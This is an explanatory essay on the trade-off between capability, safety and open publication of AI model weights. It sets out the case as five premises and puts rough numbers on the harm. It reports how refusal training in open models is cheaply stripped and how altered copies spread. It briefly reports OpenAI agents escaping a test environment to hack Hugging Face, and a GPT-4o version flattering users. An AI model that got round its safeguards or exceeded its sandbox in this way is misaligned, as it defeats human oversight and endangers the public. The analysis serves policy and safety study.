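# Can AI be powerful, safe and open at once? The three-way trade-off over model weights

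## What the claim says: powerful, safe and open

A common claim in debates about artificial intelligence is that a model can be any two of powerful, safe and open, but never all three. If so, a developer has three choices. It can keep a powerful model reasonably safe by keeping it closed, so that people can use it only through the developer's own service. It can publish a powerful model and accept that some people will do harm with it. Or it can publish a model that is too weak to do much harm. The dispute is about a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model without permission.

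Real models fit these choices only roughly. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, is the obvious powerful closed model. In *AI #195*, from November 2026, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared it with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which is also closed. The two tied on one broad index of ability, and Fable led by three points on another. But Fable is safe only to a degree. According to *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*, a July 2026 opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, people jailbroke its predecessor, Fable 5, as soon as it came out, which means they found ways of asking that got around its safeguards.

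GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, is a powerful open model. A month later, Anthropic reported that it poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its report deserves some care. GLM-5.3 is also slightly behind the best models. In October, the top eight on the testing company Artificial Analysis's leaderboard were all closed, and open models were a few months behind.

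A safe, open and weak model is hard to find. The best candidate may be gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025 after testing the effects of tampering, and which is now small and dated. But it was nearly as capable as OpenAI's best closed model of the day in an area that matters for safety. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that it scored only 1.2 percentage points lower on a test of practical laboratory know-how relevant to biological weapons. Its safeguards can also be removed. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Peter Garraghan of the security company Mindgard says, "Every open-weight model has an abliterated version of it." An abliterated version is a copy that no longer refuses requests.

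### Weights, training and refusals

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, is a very long calculation. It turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each fragment of text that might come next. The code for this is fairly short. The model's knowledge is stored in its weights. Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

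The weights start out as random numbers. In pre-training, the model guesses the next fragment of a text, and the training program adjusts each weight slightly to make the right guess more likely. The program repeats this over an enormous body of writing, and most of the computing goes into this stage. The model learns grammar, programming, chemistry and virology without any separation between the knowledge its makers want it to have and the knowledge they would rather it didn't.

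Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller set of examples, so it costs a small fraction as much. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts. Developers use fine-tuning to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Part of that work is refusal training, in which they give the model requests for, say, help making a nerve agent, and adjust the weights until it declines. This changes how the model responds but doesn't remove its knowledge of the chemistry. Because fine-tuning takes only the weights, some examples and some hardware, a person who has downloaded the model can train it to comply by using examples in which it does.

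A closed model is one whose weights never leave the developer's control. Users send text through a website, an app or a programming interface and get text back, and the developer can screen what they send, close an account or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, and the developer has none of these controls over the copies. "Open source" properly means more than downloadable weights. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an open-source model as one that comes with its essential components, such as weights, code, training data and documentation, on terms that let people use and change it for any purpose, although experts still disagree about which components must be public.

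### Three slippery words

"Powerful" can mean general ability of the kind leaderboards measure, such as writing software or reasoning through a long problem. It can also mean ability in the few fields where a capable helper could do enormous damage, chiefly cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The two tend to rise together, but not at exactly the same rate. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability.

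The claim depends on what "powerful" means. If it means good at helping with weapons, the claim is nearly true by definition, since publishing such a model makes that help available to everyone. If it means general ability, the claim assumes that general ability always brings dangerous ability with it. Some people disagree. The Hindustan Times piece calls for America to build the world's most capable open-weight model "with the dangerous capabilities stripped out before release", a plan that works only if developers can remove the dangerous abilities and keep the general ones.

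"Safe" also has two meanings. A model can be safe from misuse, meaning that people cannot get it to help them hurt others. It can also be safe from misalignment, which is a tendency to act against the intentions of the people who build or use it and, in the extreme case, could lead to AI systems taking control away from humans. Open weights affect these two risks differently. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an online essay, estimates that openly releasing models able to help amateurs significantly with weapons of mass destruction would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, though this figure is the writer's judgement and not a measurement. The essay also argues that open weights can lower the risk of an AI takeover, other things equal, because they speed up safety research and make the public more aware of what AI can do. This position is coherent,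 and someone who holds it cannot give a yes-or-no answer to whether open models are less safe.

"Open" causes the most confusion. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, uses "open-sourcing" to mean making a model's architecture and weights freely available, which most people now call open-weight release. Strict open source also includes the training data and code needed to rebuild the model. In a much looser sense, a product is open if anyone may use it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used "open" in a similar way in an early email to colleagues, reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI means that everyone should benefit from AI once it is built, and that this is compatible with keeping the science private.

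On this loosest reading, even a closed model behind a public website is open, so there is no puzzle. The claim is about models whose weights are public. Their data and code can stay private, because the weights alone are enough to run and retrain a model.

### Impossible, or just not possible yet

People who make the claim disagree about how strong it is, often without saying so.

The strong form of the claim is that a model cannot, even in principle, be powerful, safe and open at once. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, which the blogger Scott Alexander published in August 2026, reasons that an open-weight model is outside central control by design, so it is "impossible to permanently align" against misuse or loss of control, because anybody can download it and train the good behaviour away. Mowshowitz is blunter in a July heading in *AI #179 Part 2*, "Open Weights Frontier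 Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This", where "frontier" models are the most capable of their time. He concedes that the level of ability at which this starts to matter has turned out higher than he expected. Neither writer thinks the claim settles what to do. Alexander is neutral on open weights and would not spend effort on a ban now, and Mowshowitz allows that somebody might think releasing such models is worthwhile even though it is unsafe.

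The weak form says that nobody can make a model powerful, safe and open at once with present methods. The technical literature roughly supports this view. Bengio and colleagues describe the safeguards on open-weight models as relatively easy to remove, rate the filtering of training data as the hardest to strip out, and call for research into making models durably "unlearn" dangerous abilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls it unclear how effective the safeguards will be. According to *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), stopping unauthorised people from steering highly capable open models "remains an unsolved engineering problem", which leaves open the possibility of a solution. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, from September 2025, found faults in every proposed safeguard but said it was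 far too early to write them off.

A single safeguard that survives determined attack on a powerful model would refute the weak form. The strong form is harder to test, because even a hundred broken safeguards would not show conclusively that the next one will fail. Proving the strong form requires an argument that covers methods nobody has invented yet.

The claim also depends on what "impossible" means. Somebody with enough data and computing power can teach almost any model almost anything, or train a dangerous one from scratch, so published weights make little difference to that person. Since no safeguard can withstand unlimited effort, "impossible" has to mean that no safeguard can make the effort of overcoming it large enough to matter, and researchers can measure that effort.

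### What "pick two" adds

People often shorten the claim to "pick two". This implies that AI can't be powerful, safe and open at once, but can be powerful and safe, powerful and open, or safe and open.

Computer scientists are used to results showing that any two of three properties can be achieved together, but not all three. The best known is the CAP theorem, about databases spread over many machines. Its three properties are consistency (every user sees the same data), availability (every request gets an answer) and tolerance of broken connections between machines. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) groups it with two other classic theorems, one of them Kenneth Arrow's on voting, as results of this kind.

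*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) establishes a similar three-way trade-off for AI agents, which are models that act on someone's behalf. Ideally, an agent would choose the most useful action, report its confidence accurately, and act without asking a human for approval. The paper proves that, on tasks with real uncertainty and under a rule that enforces a meaningful safety standard, an agent can have any two of these in full but not all three. For example, an agent that gives up full usefulness can replace a risky action with a reliable one whenever it is unsure, which lets it be honest about its confidence and act alone. An agent may still have a good deal of all three, and the paper calls the result a structural trade-off rather than a catastrophic failure.

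The claim about open weights is usually made without this kind of support. It is easy to accept that a model can be powerful and open, since such models exist, or safe and open, since a weak open model does little harm. It is more doubtful that a model can be both powerful and safe, as closed developers say theirs are. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* recounts how OpenAI's own agents escaped a testing environment in the summer of 2026 and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which did not require anyone to publish weights. Astral Codex Ten makes the general point: "Currently nobody knows how to align AI".

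If that is right and no powerful model is safe yet, then no model is powerful, safe and open, but openness is not the reason. A developer who keeps a powerful model closed does not make it safe by doing so. A person can therefore accept that no model has all three properties while rejecting the advice to keep powerful models closed.

### Where the idea came from

The three-word form has no established author, but the ideas behind it are about a decade old. In the January 2016 email quoted above, Sutskever reasoned that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind. He thought it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer.

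The public argument took shape in 2023. On July 25 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that once a developer releases a model in an uncontrolled way, "It's entirely out of your hands", according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*. He added that the open models of the time carried fairly limited risks. Seger and colleagues made the case more carefully later that year. They accepted that open release had brought large net benefits for most software, and for most AI so far. But they argued that for some highly capable models likely to arrive soon, the risks might be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits, in which case developers should not open-source them, "at least not initially". This claim is weaker than "pick two" because it covers only models above some level of capability and allows for opening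 them later.

Evidence and objections followed within weeks. Researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio took Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had released, and cheaply removed its safeguards, after which it would answer questions about obtaining the 1918 influenza virus. Their colleague jefftk (2023), in *Public Weights?*, liked much of the work but thought it was unclear which of two messages it was meant to send. David Evan Harris (2023), in *How to Regulate Unsecured "Open-Source" AI*, wanted the law to treat such "unsecured" systems like any other high-risk AI, with no exemptions. On the other side, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warned that controlling models, rather than what people do with them, could create an imbalance of power severe enough to destroy society. The paper accepts that powerful AI may be dangerous but disputes that closing it is the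 safe option.

By 2026 the claim existed in several versions. Alexander and Mowshowitz hold the strong one. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon goes further, saying in a remark Mowshowitz quotes that nobody can consistently expect human-level AI soon and also favour open source. Roon traces the point back to Sutskever's email. Mowshowitz thinks this is overstated, since a person can support open release up to some level of ability. Anthropic's official position sets a threshold of that sort. In July, Amodei replied to an open letter from technology companies defending open weights, and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His colleague Guillaume Princen has since said, less conditionally, that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition".

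Others reject the terms of the choice. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Parth Asawa and Joseph Gonzalez object to a two-way version, in which the public must take either unsafe open models or a few very powerful companies. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from October 2026, argues that there is a zone, "even if it is narrow", where an open model is strong enough to compete and safe enough to publish. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's technology chief, Krikorian (2026), disputes the premise that closed weights give anyone control, pointing out that a company's power to revoke access comes from its contract with its customers, and that the people Amodei worries about were never customers.

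## The argument as five premises

Krikorian doubts that closed weights give a developer much control, while the Manhattan Institute thinks a developer can find a model that is both worth publishing and safe to publish. These objections attack different steps of the case against open release, and the steps are hard to see while the case is only three words long. In full, it has five premises:

1. Danger: above some level of ability, a model gives serious help to people who want to do great harm.
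2. Entanglement: a developer cannot take that ability out without losing the model's general power.
3. Removal: anyone who has the published weights can cheaply remove the safeguards in them.
4. No recall: a developer can neither monitor a release nor undo it.
5. No offset: neither existing tools nor better defences cancel the added danger.

The conclusion is that a powerful open release is unsafe. People who make the argument usually state only some of the premises. Amodei, for example, combines two of them, removal and no recall, in one sentence of the July statement he wrote for Anthropic. He says that it is very difficult to put guardrails on open weights or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw them.

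Suppose a developer publishes a model above the dangerous level. By the danger premise, it will help attackers unless something prevents this. The developer could remove the dangerous ability before release, but the entanglement premise rules this out. It could build safeguards into the weights, but by the removal premise, attackers will strip them out. It could watch for abuse and stop it after release, but the no-recall premise rules this out. The release might still add no danger overall, because attackers already had something as good or because defenders got better, but the no-offset premise rules out both. If there is no other way to prevent the harm, the conclusion follows.

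Read loosely, though, the premises mean only that each remedy is incomplete, and several incomplete remedies may add up to a good one. For example, a developer might filter out half of the dangerous knowledge and add a safeguard that takes a skilled person a month to strip, while governments speed up vaccine production. For the argument to be valid, the premises have to mean that all the remedies together still leave more danger than people are willing to accept. The valid version therefore depends on how much danger remains and how much people will accept, which "pick two" leaves out.

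### What would make each premise false

The Danger premise would be false of a model if people planning an attack did no better with its help than without any AI. The best evidence is a trial that gives the same task to people with and without the model. More often, developers test what the model itself can do. A high score on these tests supports the premise, but a low score leaves the question open. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that such tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." In the same month, Anthropic acknowledged that, despite extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction.

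In biology, physical obstacles might make the danger premise false even for a very knowledgeable model. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, break a biological attack into six stages, from choosing a pathogen to evading detection. An attacker has to get through all of them, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Perfect advice on a stage that attackers already pass half the time can at most double their overall chance, which would still be tiny if the laboratory work nearly always fails. But the paper warns against taking too much comfort from this, because some stages, such as getting hold of a pathogen, offer several routes, and an attacker needs only one of them to work.

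Reports of real misuse are weaker evidence than they look. According to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. This shows that criminals use open models, but not how much less they would have done without one.

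The entanglement premise would be false if a developer built a model that kept up with its rivals on general tests but did badly on tests of dangerous abilities, even after an expert had tried to retrain it. The natural way to check is to compare two models that differ only in whether the developer removed the dangerous ability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* says only that the skills in biology, chemistry and programming that make models valuable "seem to also be the ones" that make them dangerous. Some developers are now trying to separate the two. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The premise may also hold in cybersecurity but fail in biology, since programmers have to find security holes to fix them, whereas very few users need to know how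 to make a virus more contagious.

To refute the removal premise, someone would have to build a safeguard that is about as hard to remove as the dangerous ability is to get some other way. So far, the evidence mostly supports the premise. It comes from testers who attack safeguards with a stated amount of data, computing power and skill. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods for making models forget dangerous knowledge. Some of the contributors work at Z.ai, which publishes GLM-5.3, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the weakness of open safeguards.

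Tse and colleagues also point out that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and share the result, after which ordinary users need only download it. A safeguard that would stop 99 attackers in 100 may therefore protect nobody for long if the hundredth shares the modified model. However, the largest models take a lot of hardware and expertise to run and retrain, so under the framework this risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, at least for frontier models.

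The no-recall premise depends less on evidence, because it mostly describes what publishing is. Once strangers have copies of the weights, the developer can't roll them all back or make sure they receive updates (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025). Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open models come with "no undo button", and they don't expect much from licences either. Meta's licence forbade military uses, but Chinese users allegedly used its models for military purposes anyway.

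Still, some control is possible after release. A website can delete the copies it hosts, and a cloud company can refuse to run a model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Such measures affect copies that pass through a company, but not those on private machines. Because a release can't be fully recalled, errors in the other premises are also more serious. A developer can later release a model it wrongly kept closed but can't take back one it wrongly published.

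The no-offset premise could fail if attackers already have help as good as the new model's, because releasing it would then add little. Testing this means comparing the new model with the best existing alternative, and researchers often disagree about what that is. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* calls it unclear how much risk open models will add compared with closed ones.

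Defenders may also gain more from the release than attackers do. The July open letter in favour of open weights, which Microsoft (2026) hosts on its website, compares them to open-source software, where public code can be more secure than secret code because more people look for flaws. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the comparison holds for only some targets. Software that gets frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, can be fairly resilient. Power and water systems may run for years or decades without a fix, because operators can't switch them off or the company that wrote the software has gone out of business. Defences against an engineered virus also take much longer to make than the virus. Amodei agrees about biology, and says such a defence would take multiple years even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that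 sped up COVID-19 vaccines. The letter's comparison therefore fits well-maintained software much better than it fits pathogens.

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests a different, political kind of offset. He expects AI to make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times more effective, and governments to panic and ban everything after the first few deaths. He admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no small attack in time to serve as a warning. The no-recall premise weakens his argument further, because a ban can stop the next release but can't delete the copies people already have.

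### Which premises can change

The no-recall premise follows from what it means to publish weights, and so does part of the removal premise, since people who have the weights can change them. The only invention that could prevent this is weights that stop working outside approved hardware, and those would hardly count as published. Whether safeguards can be removed "cheaply" depends on engineering, and one good laboratory result could change how much time, data and skill it takes. The entanglement premise also depends on engineering, specifically on how models store what they learn and how well developers can choose what to teach them.

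The danger and no-offset premises depend on the world as well as on the model. As models improve, the danger premise becomes true of more releases each year. The no-offset premise can shift in either direction within weeks. For example, a strong new model from a rival gives attackers an alternative, and a wave of automatic software repairs leaves them with fewer targets. A finding that a release was safe in March is therefore weak evidence that a similar release would be safe in December.

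Anyone who holds the strong form of the claim, that no method could ever make a powerful open model safe, is therefore predicting that the engineering premises will stay true. Amodei does not go that far, and writes that testing should settle whether open models pose more risk and whether developers can reduce it. He mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in modules as one promising method.

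### Putting a number on "safe"

Since the valid argument needs an amount of danger, it helps to write the amount down:

Added expected harm per year = attempts per year × (chance of success with the open model − chance of success with the best alternative) × harm per success

The formula measures marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. A release is safe, in this sense, if its marginal risk is below an agreed limit. OpenAI used the same idea when it tested gpt-oss. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), it gave marginal risk more weight than in its earlier releases because it could do so little once the weights were released.

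If the danger premise is true, the chance of success with the open model is substantial. If the entanglement and removal premises are true, the developer can't lower that chance before release, and if the no-recall premise is true, the developer can't lower it afterwards. If the no-offset premise is true, the chance of success with the best alternative stays low and the harm per success stays high.

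Suppose, as an invented example, that people make ten serious attempts a year at a mass-casualty attack. Each has a 3% chance of success with the open model and a 1% chance with the best alternative, and each success kills 10,000 people. Releasing the open model then adds 10 × (0.03 − 0.01) × 10,000 = 2,000 expected deaths a year. The table changes one of these numbers at a time.

| Invented case | Attempts per year | Chance with the open model | Chance with the best alternative | Deaths per success | Added expected deaths per year |
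|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without further measures | 10 | 3% | 1% | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Developer filters the training data | 10 | 1.5% | 1% | 10,000 | 500 |
| Better defences halve the harm | 10 | 3% | 1% | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Equally good alternative exists | 10 | 3% | 3% | 10,000 | 0 |

"Expected" means averaged over many years, and no single year looks like the average. In the unmitigated case, about three years in four pass without a successful attack, and the release adds one disaster roughly every five years. Past experience can therefore mislead. Alexander is reassured by Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism events, where the median number of deaths in attacks by non-state groups is zero. But the median would also be zero in the invented example, because 97% of the attempts fail, even though the rare successes cause nearly all the expected harm.

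Filtering halves the attacker's chance of success but removes three-quarters of the added harm, because the 1% chance that attackers would have without the release doesn't count against it. A partial remedy can therefore reduce the added harm by a larger proportion than it reduces the chance of success, provided the attackers' alternatives are already fairly good. If the alternatives are useless, halving the chance only halves the added harm.

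The defence row assumes that defences would have improved with or without the release. Supporters of open weights often make the stronger claim that the release itself causes the improvement. If they are right, the comparison is between a world with the model and the better defences, where 10 × 0.03 × 5,000 gives 1,500 expected deaths a year, and a world with neither, where 10 × 0.01 × 10,000 gives 1,000. The release then adds 500 deaths. If the developer also filters the data, deaths in the world with the model fall to 750, and the release saves 250 lives a year. So the best case for openness is that releasing the weights can reduce expected deaths, but it depends on evidence that defences would not have improved without the release.

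The formula can understate the risk of open release because it keeps the number of attempts fixed, while an easier attack may tempt more people. If the release raised attempts from ten to fifteen in the unmitigated case, expected deaths would rise from 1,000 to 4,500, an increase of 3,500 instead of 2,000. Anterola and colleagues allow for this by letting attempts, success and harm all change, then subtracting the total without AI from the total with it.

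### Sums with real estimates

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to real threats. In one ransomware scenario, it multiplies 10 criminal groups by 200 attacks a year each, a 6.4% chance of success and $0.8 million of harm per success, to get about $102 million a year. This is the total harm, so finding how much a model adds would require subtracting an estimate for the same groups without it. Multiplying averages also gives the wrong total if the quantities are correlated. For instance, if the groups that attack most often are also the most skilled, the true total is higher.

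Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates deaths from epidemics that lone attackers start on purpose. The model has six parameters: how many people have the relevant education, how many of them could make a virus, how many the authorities would catch or stop, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would then die. If AI systems coached people through both the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody took further precautions, expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a likely range of 1,200 to 305,000 for the higher figure. Six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the work gave a middle estimate of 8,000. The baseline is a world without such AI, so these figures would overstate what an open release adds if closed models already gave some of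 the same help.

For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues add a multiplier for the way a developer releases a model. It is 1 for access through a public service, lower for tighter access, and can be higher for open weights, since people can copy the model, retrain it and build it into attack tools. For a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company kept out of general release, they estimate that public access would add about $68 billion a year in harm, before counting any help the model gives to defenders. Even if defenders neutralised all the extra phishing and other common attacks, about $18 billion would remain. The researchers acknowledge that their inputs are rough guesses, so the exact figures deserve little trust. Even so, the estimated harm is far above the paper's $1 billion reference point with the model's weights still closed.

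### The limit decides

Whether any of these results is safe depends on the limit, and existing limits are far apart. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk partly by a threshold of $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI's safety policy sets "severe harm" at $100 billion. Righetti treats 12,000 expected deaths a year as worth about $100 billion, and at that rate the 2,000 deaths in the invented example are worth about $17 billion. That release exceeds the Californian limit but not OpenAI's, as do the versions with filtered data (about $4 billion) and with better defences (about $8 billion). Only the release that adds nothing is within both limits. The comparison is rough, because the Californian figure refers to a single incident and the example to a yearly average, but the limits differ a hundredfold, which leaves a wide margin for error.

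The trade-off over open weights is real, but it is a matter of degree. More ability usually means more added harm at any given level of safeguards, but the conclusion rests on quantities that can all be a little larger or smaller, and on a limit that people choose. An impossibility result, such as the theorem about databases, holds whatever the numbers are, and nobody can get around it by tolerating slightly more risk.

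The trade-off would become a strict impossibility if the limit were zero. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an article on the Centre for Future Generations website, notes that powerful general-purpose technologies will always carry some dual-use potential, so no powerful open model could pass. But a closed model that anyone can use through a website would also fail, so the argument would no longer single out openness. Some people might want a limit near zero for harms with no ceiling, such as human extinction. Even for such harms, the limit has been set above zero. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, Arthur Compton accepted up to a three-in-a-million chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

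Tse and colleagues build this dependence into their thresholds. They consider where people will run a model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how much harm society can absorb. They conclude that the same model can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on how resilient society is at the time of release. They also think an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Özcan and colleagues would go further and replace the choice between open and closed with several grades of openness, which a developer would earn by demonstrating safety.

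Even with a limit on each release, the total increase in risk can be large. Suppose, in the invented example, that each new open model raises the attacker's chance of success by only 0.2 percentage points, which adds 200 expected deaths a year. If the limit is 500 added deaths a year, every release passes. After ten releases the chance has risen from 1% to 3% and the expected yearly toll by 2,000 deaths, the same as if one developer had published the most dangerous model at once. Tse and colleagues point out that small increases can add up, and recommend that developers regularly check whether the running total should change the threshold for the next release.

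## What changes when weights are published

To keep the running total that Tse and colleagues recommend, a developer has to know how dangerous each of its models is in other people's hands. Experience with a closed service is a poor guide to this danger, because most of the service's safeguards are not released with the weights.

### Six safeguards

A closed service typically has these six:

| Safeguard | In a closed service | Once the weights are public |
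|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model declines harmful requests | Goes out with the weights, but anyone who has them can train it away |
| Filters | Separate programs block harmful requests and answers | Whoever runs the model decides whether to use any |
| Account monitoring | Staff and software look for patterns of abuse | The developer can't see what happens on other people's machines |
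| Bans | The developer closes an abuser's account | A private copy needs no account |
| Updates | The developer fixes the model for everyone at once | Each user decides whether to install the new version |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | The developer can stop distributing it, but existing copies keep working |

Refusal training changes the weights, so every copy includes its effect. The other five are programs, staff and decisions on the developer's side, and they work because every request and answer passes through the developer's computers. When somebody runs a copy on a private machine, the requests and answers never reach those computers. A developer can publish its filters along with the model. Stephen Casper of MIT and 21 co-authors think this can be very valuable, but they point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone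 with the model can trivially switch the filters off.

Whoever runs an open model can add back some of the missing safeguards. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, which recommends that companies add their own input filters, rate limits and human oversight because the original provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable". A cloud company that hosts an open model can do the same for its customers. These measures protect a well-meaning operator from its users, but they do nothing about an operator who wants to write malware and leaves the filters out.

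Developers can also partly replace monitoring after they publish weights. Tse and colleagues suggest studying abuse of similar models on hosted services and watching the altered copies of a model that people post on public sites. These methods can show what kinds of misuse are happening, but rarely who is responsible.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it has no real substitute for being able to update or withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. If testers had found a similar fault in gpt-oss-120b, the open model it published that August, OpenAI could only have posted a better version and asked people to switch. The model had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper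 and colleagues wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies which build products on an open model inherit its flaws, so one unfixed fault can persist in many products whose users have never heard of the original model.

### Why refusals are easy to undo

Once a model's weights are published, any protection against a determined misuser has to be in the weights themselves. For most models, that protection is refusal training, which leaves the model's knowledge in place.

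The first strong evidence of how easily people can undo a model's refusal training came in 2023, when Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, retrained Meta's Llama 2 to stop refusing. Its director, Jeffrey Ladish, told Vox that a few hundred examples were enough, that the job cost about $200 even for the largest version, and that the model remained as helpful as before. A few hundred short exchanges can't teach a model virology or software engineering, so the retraining must have changed whether the model answers without changing what it knows. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists several similar results, including one that used about a hundred examples.

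Removing a model's safeguards has since become easier. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Financial Times reporters used a free tool to remove the safeguards from Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice sells AI safety testing, says in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News, 2026) that this used to take a senior employee at a leading lab and can now be done on a $400 laptop.

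These results support the removal premise for small and medium models, but they are weaker evidence about the largest. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion weights, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3, which is too large for a laptop to hold. The reporters showed that the altered models respond. Whether the responses would get an amateur any closer to a weapon is a separate question, which belongs to the danger premise.

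Some developers are trying to build safeguards that take much longer to remove. Casper and colleagues doubt this will be enough, because even an attack with thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are also unsure whether having to find suitable training data would slow an attacker much.

Refusals can also disappear by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. A law firm that trains an open model on its contracts could therefore weaken the model's safeguards without meaning to or noticing.

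### How quickly altered copies appear

Most people who want a model without safeguards don't need to alter it themselves. The creator of the tool that the reporters used told them he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. In September 2025, weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss, Transformer reported that hundreds of altered versions already existed.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) has the most thorough count of models whose safeguards were deliberately removed. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models posted between January 2024 and early March 2026, had GPT-5 sort 17,727 candidates, and found 3,471 original models of this kind. People produced about 89 a month before a free tool for removing safeguards came out in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. Other people then compress the models to run on ordinary computers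 and repost them. 10a Labs counted 8,164 such copies, or 2.4 for each original. If Hugging Face deletes an original, the copies remain under other accounts, and often on other sites.

10a Labs concludes that the supply resists enforcement, but its figures suggest that hosts have more influence, at least over casual users. Three accounts posted 52% of the compressed copies, so a host could remove about half of them by acting against those accounts. One of the three, with 936 copies, had disappeared from Hugging Face by the time 10a Labs published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly considers removal by hosts a significant barrier for many casual misusers but not for motivated ones, who can get a copy elsewhere.

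The size of this collection doesn't measure the danger very well. About 41% of the altered models have between 3 and 8 billion weights, so they run easily on laptops but are much weaker than the best models. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use such models. It classed a quarter as explicitly malicious, meaning built for things like hacking or fraud, and the rest as ambiguous. The largest group were chatbots that don't refuse requests.

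### Released weights can gain ability

A published model can become more capable after its release, because people keep finding better ways to train and use models and can apply them to old weights. That makes it more important that publication can't be undone. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) predicted that models like Llama 2 might become much more capable in some areas with only minor changes.

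The clearest example involves reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba that was not a reasoning model. They collected 1,000 hard questions with worked solutions from one of Google's reasoning models, and trained the Qwen model on them for 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training. On a 30-problem American school mathematics competition, the model went from 8 correct answers to 15. When they also kept it from stopping early, it got 17, which was better than o1-preview, a closed reasoning model that OpenAI had introduced only months earlier.

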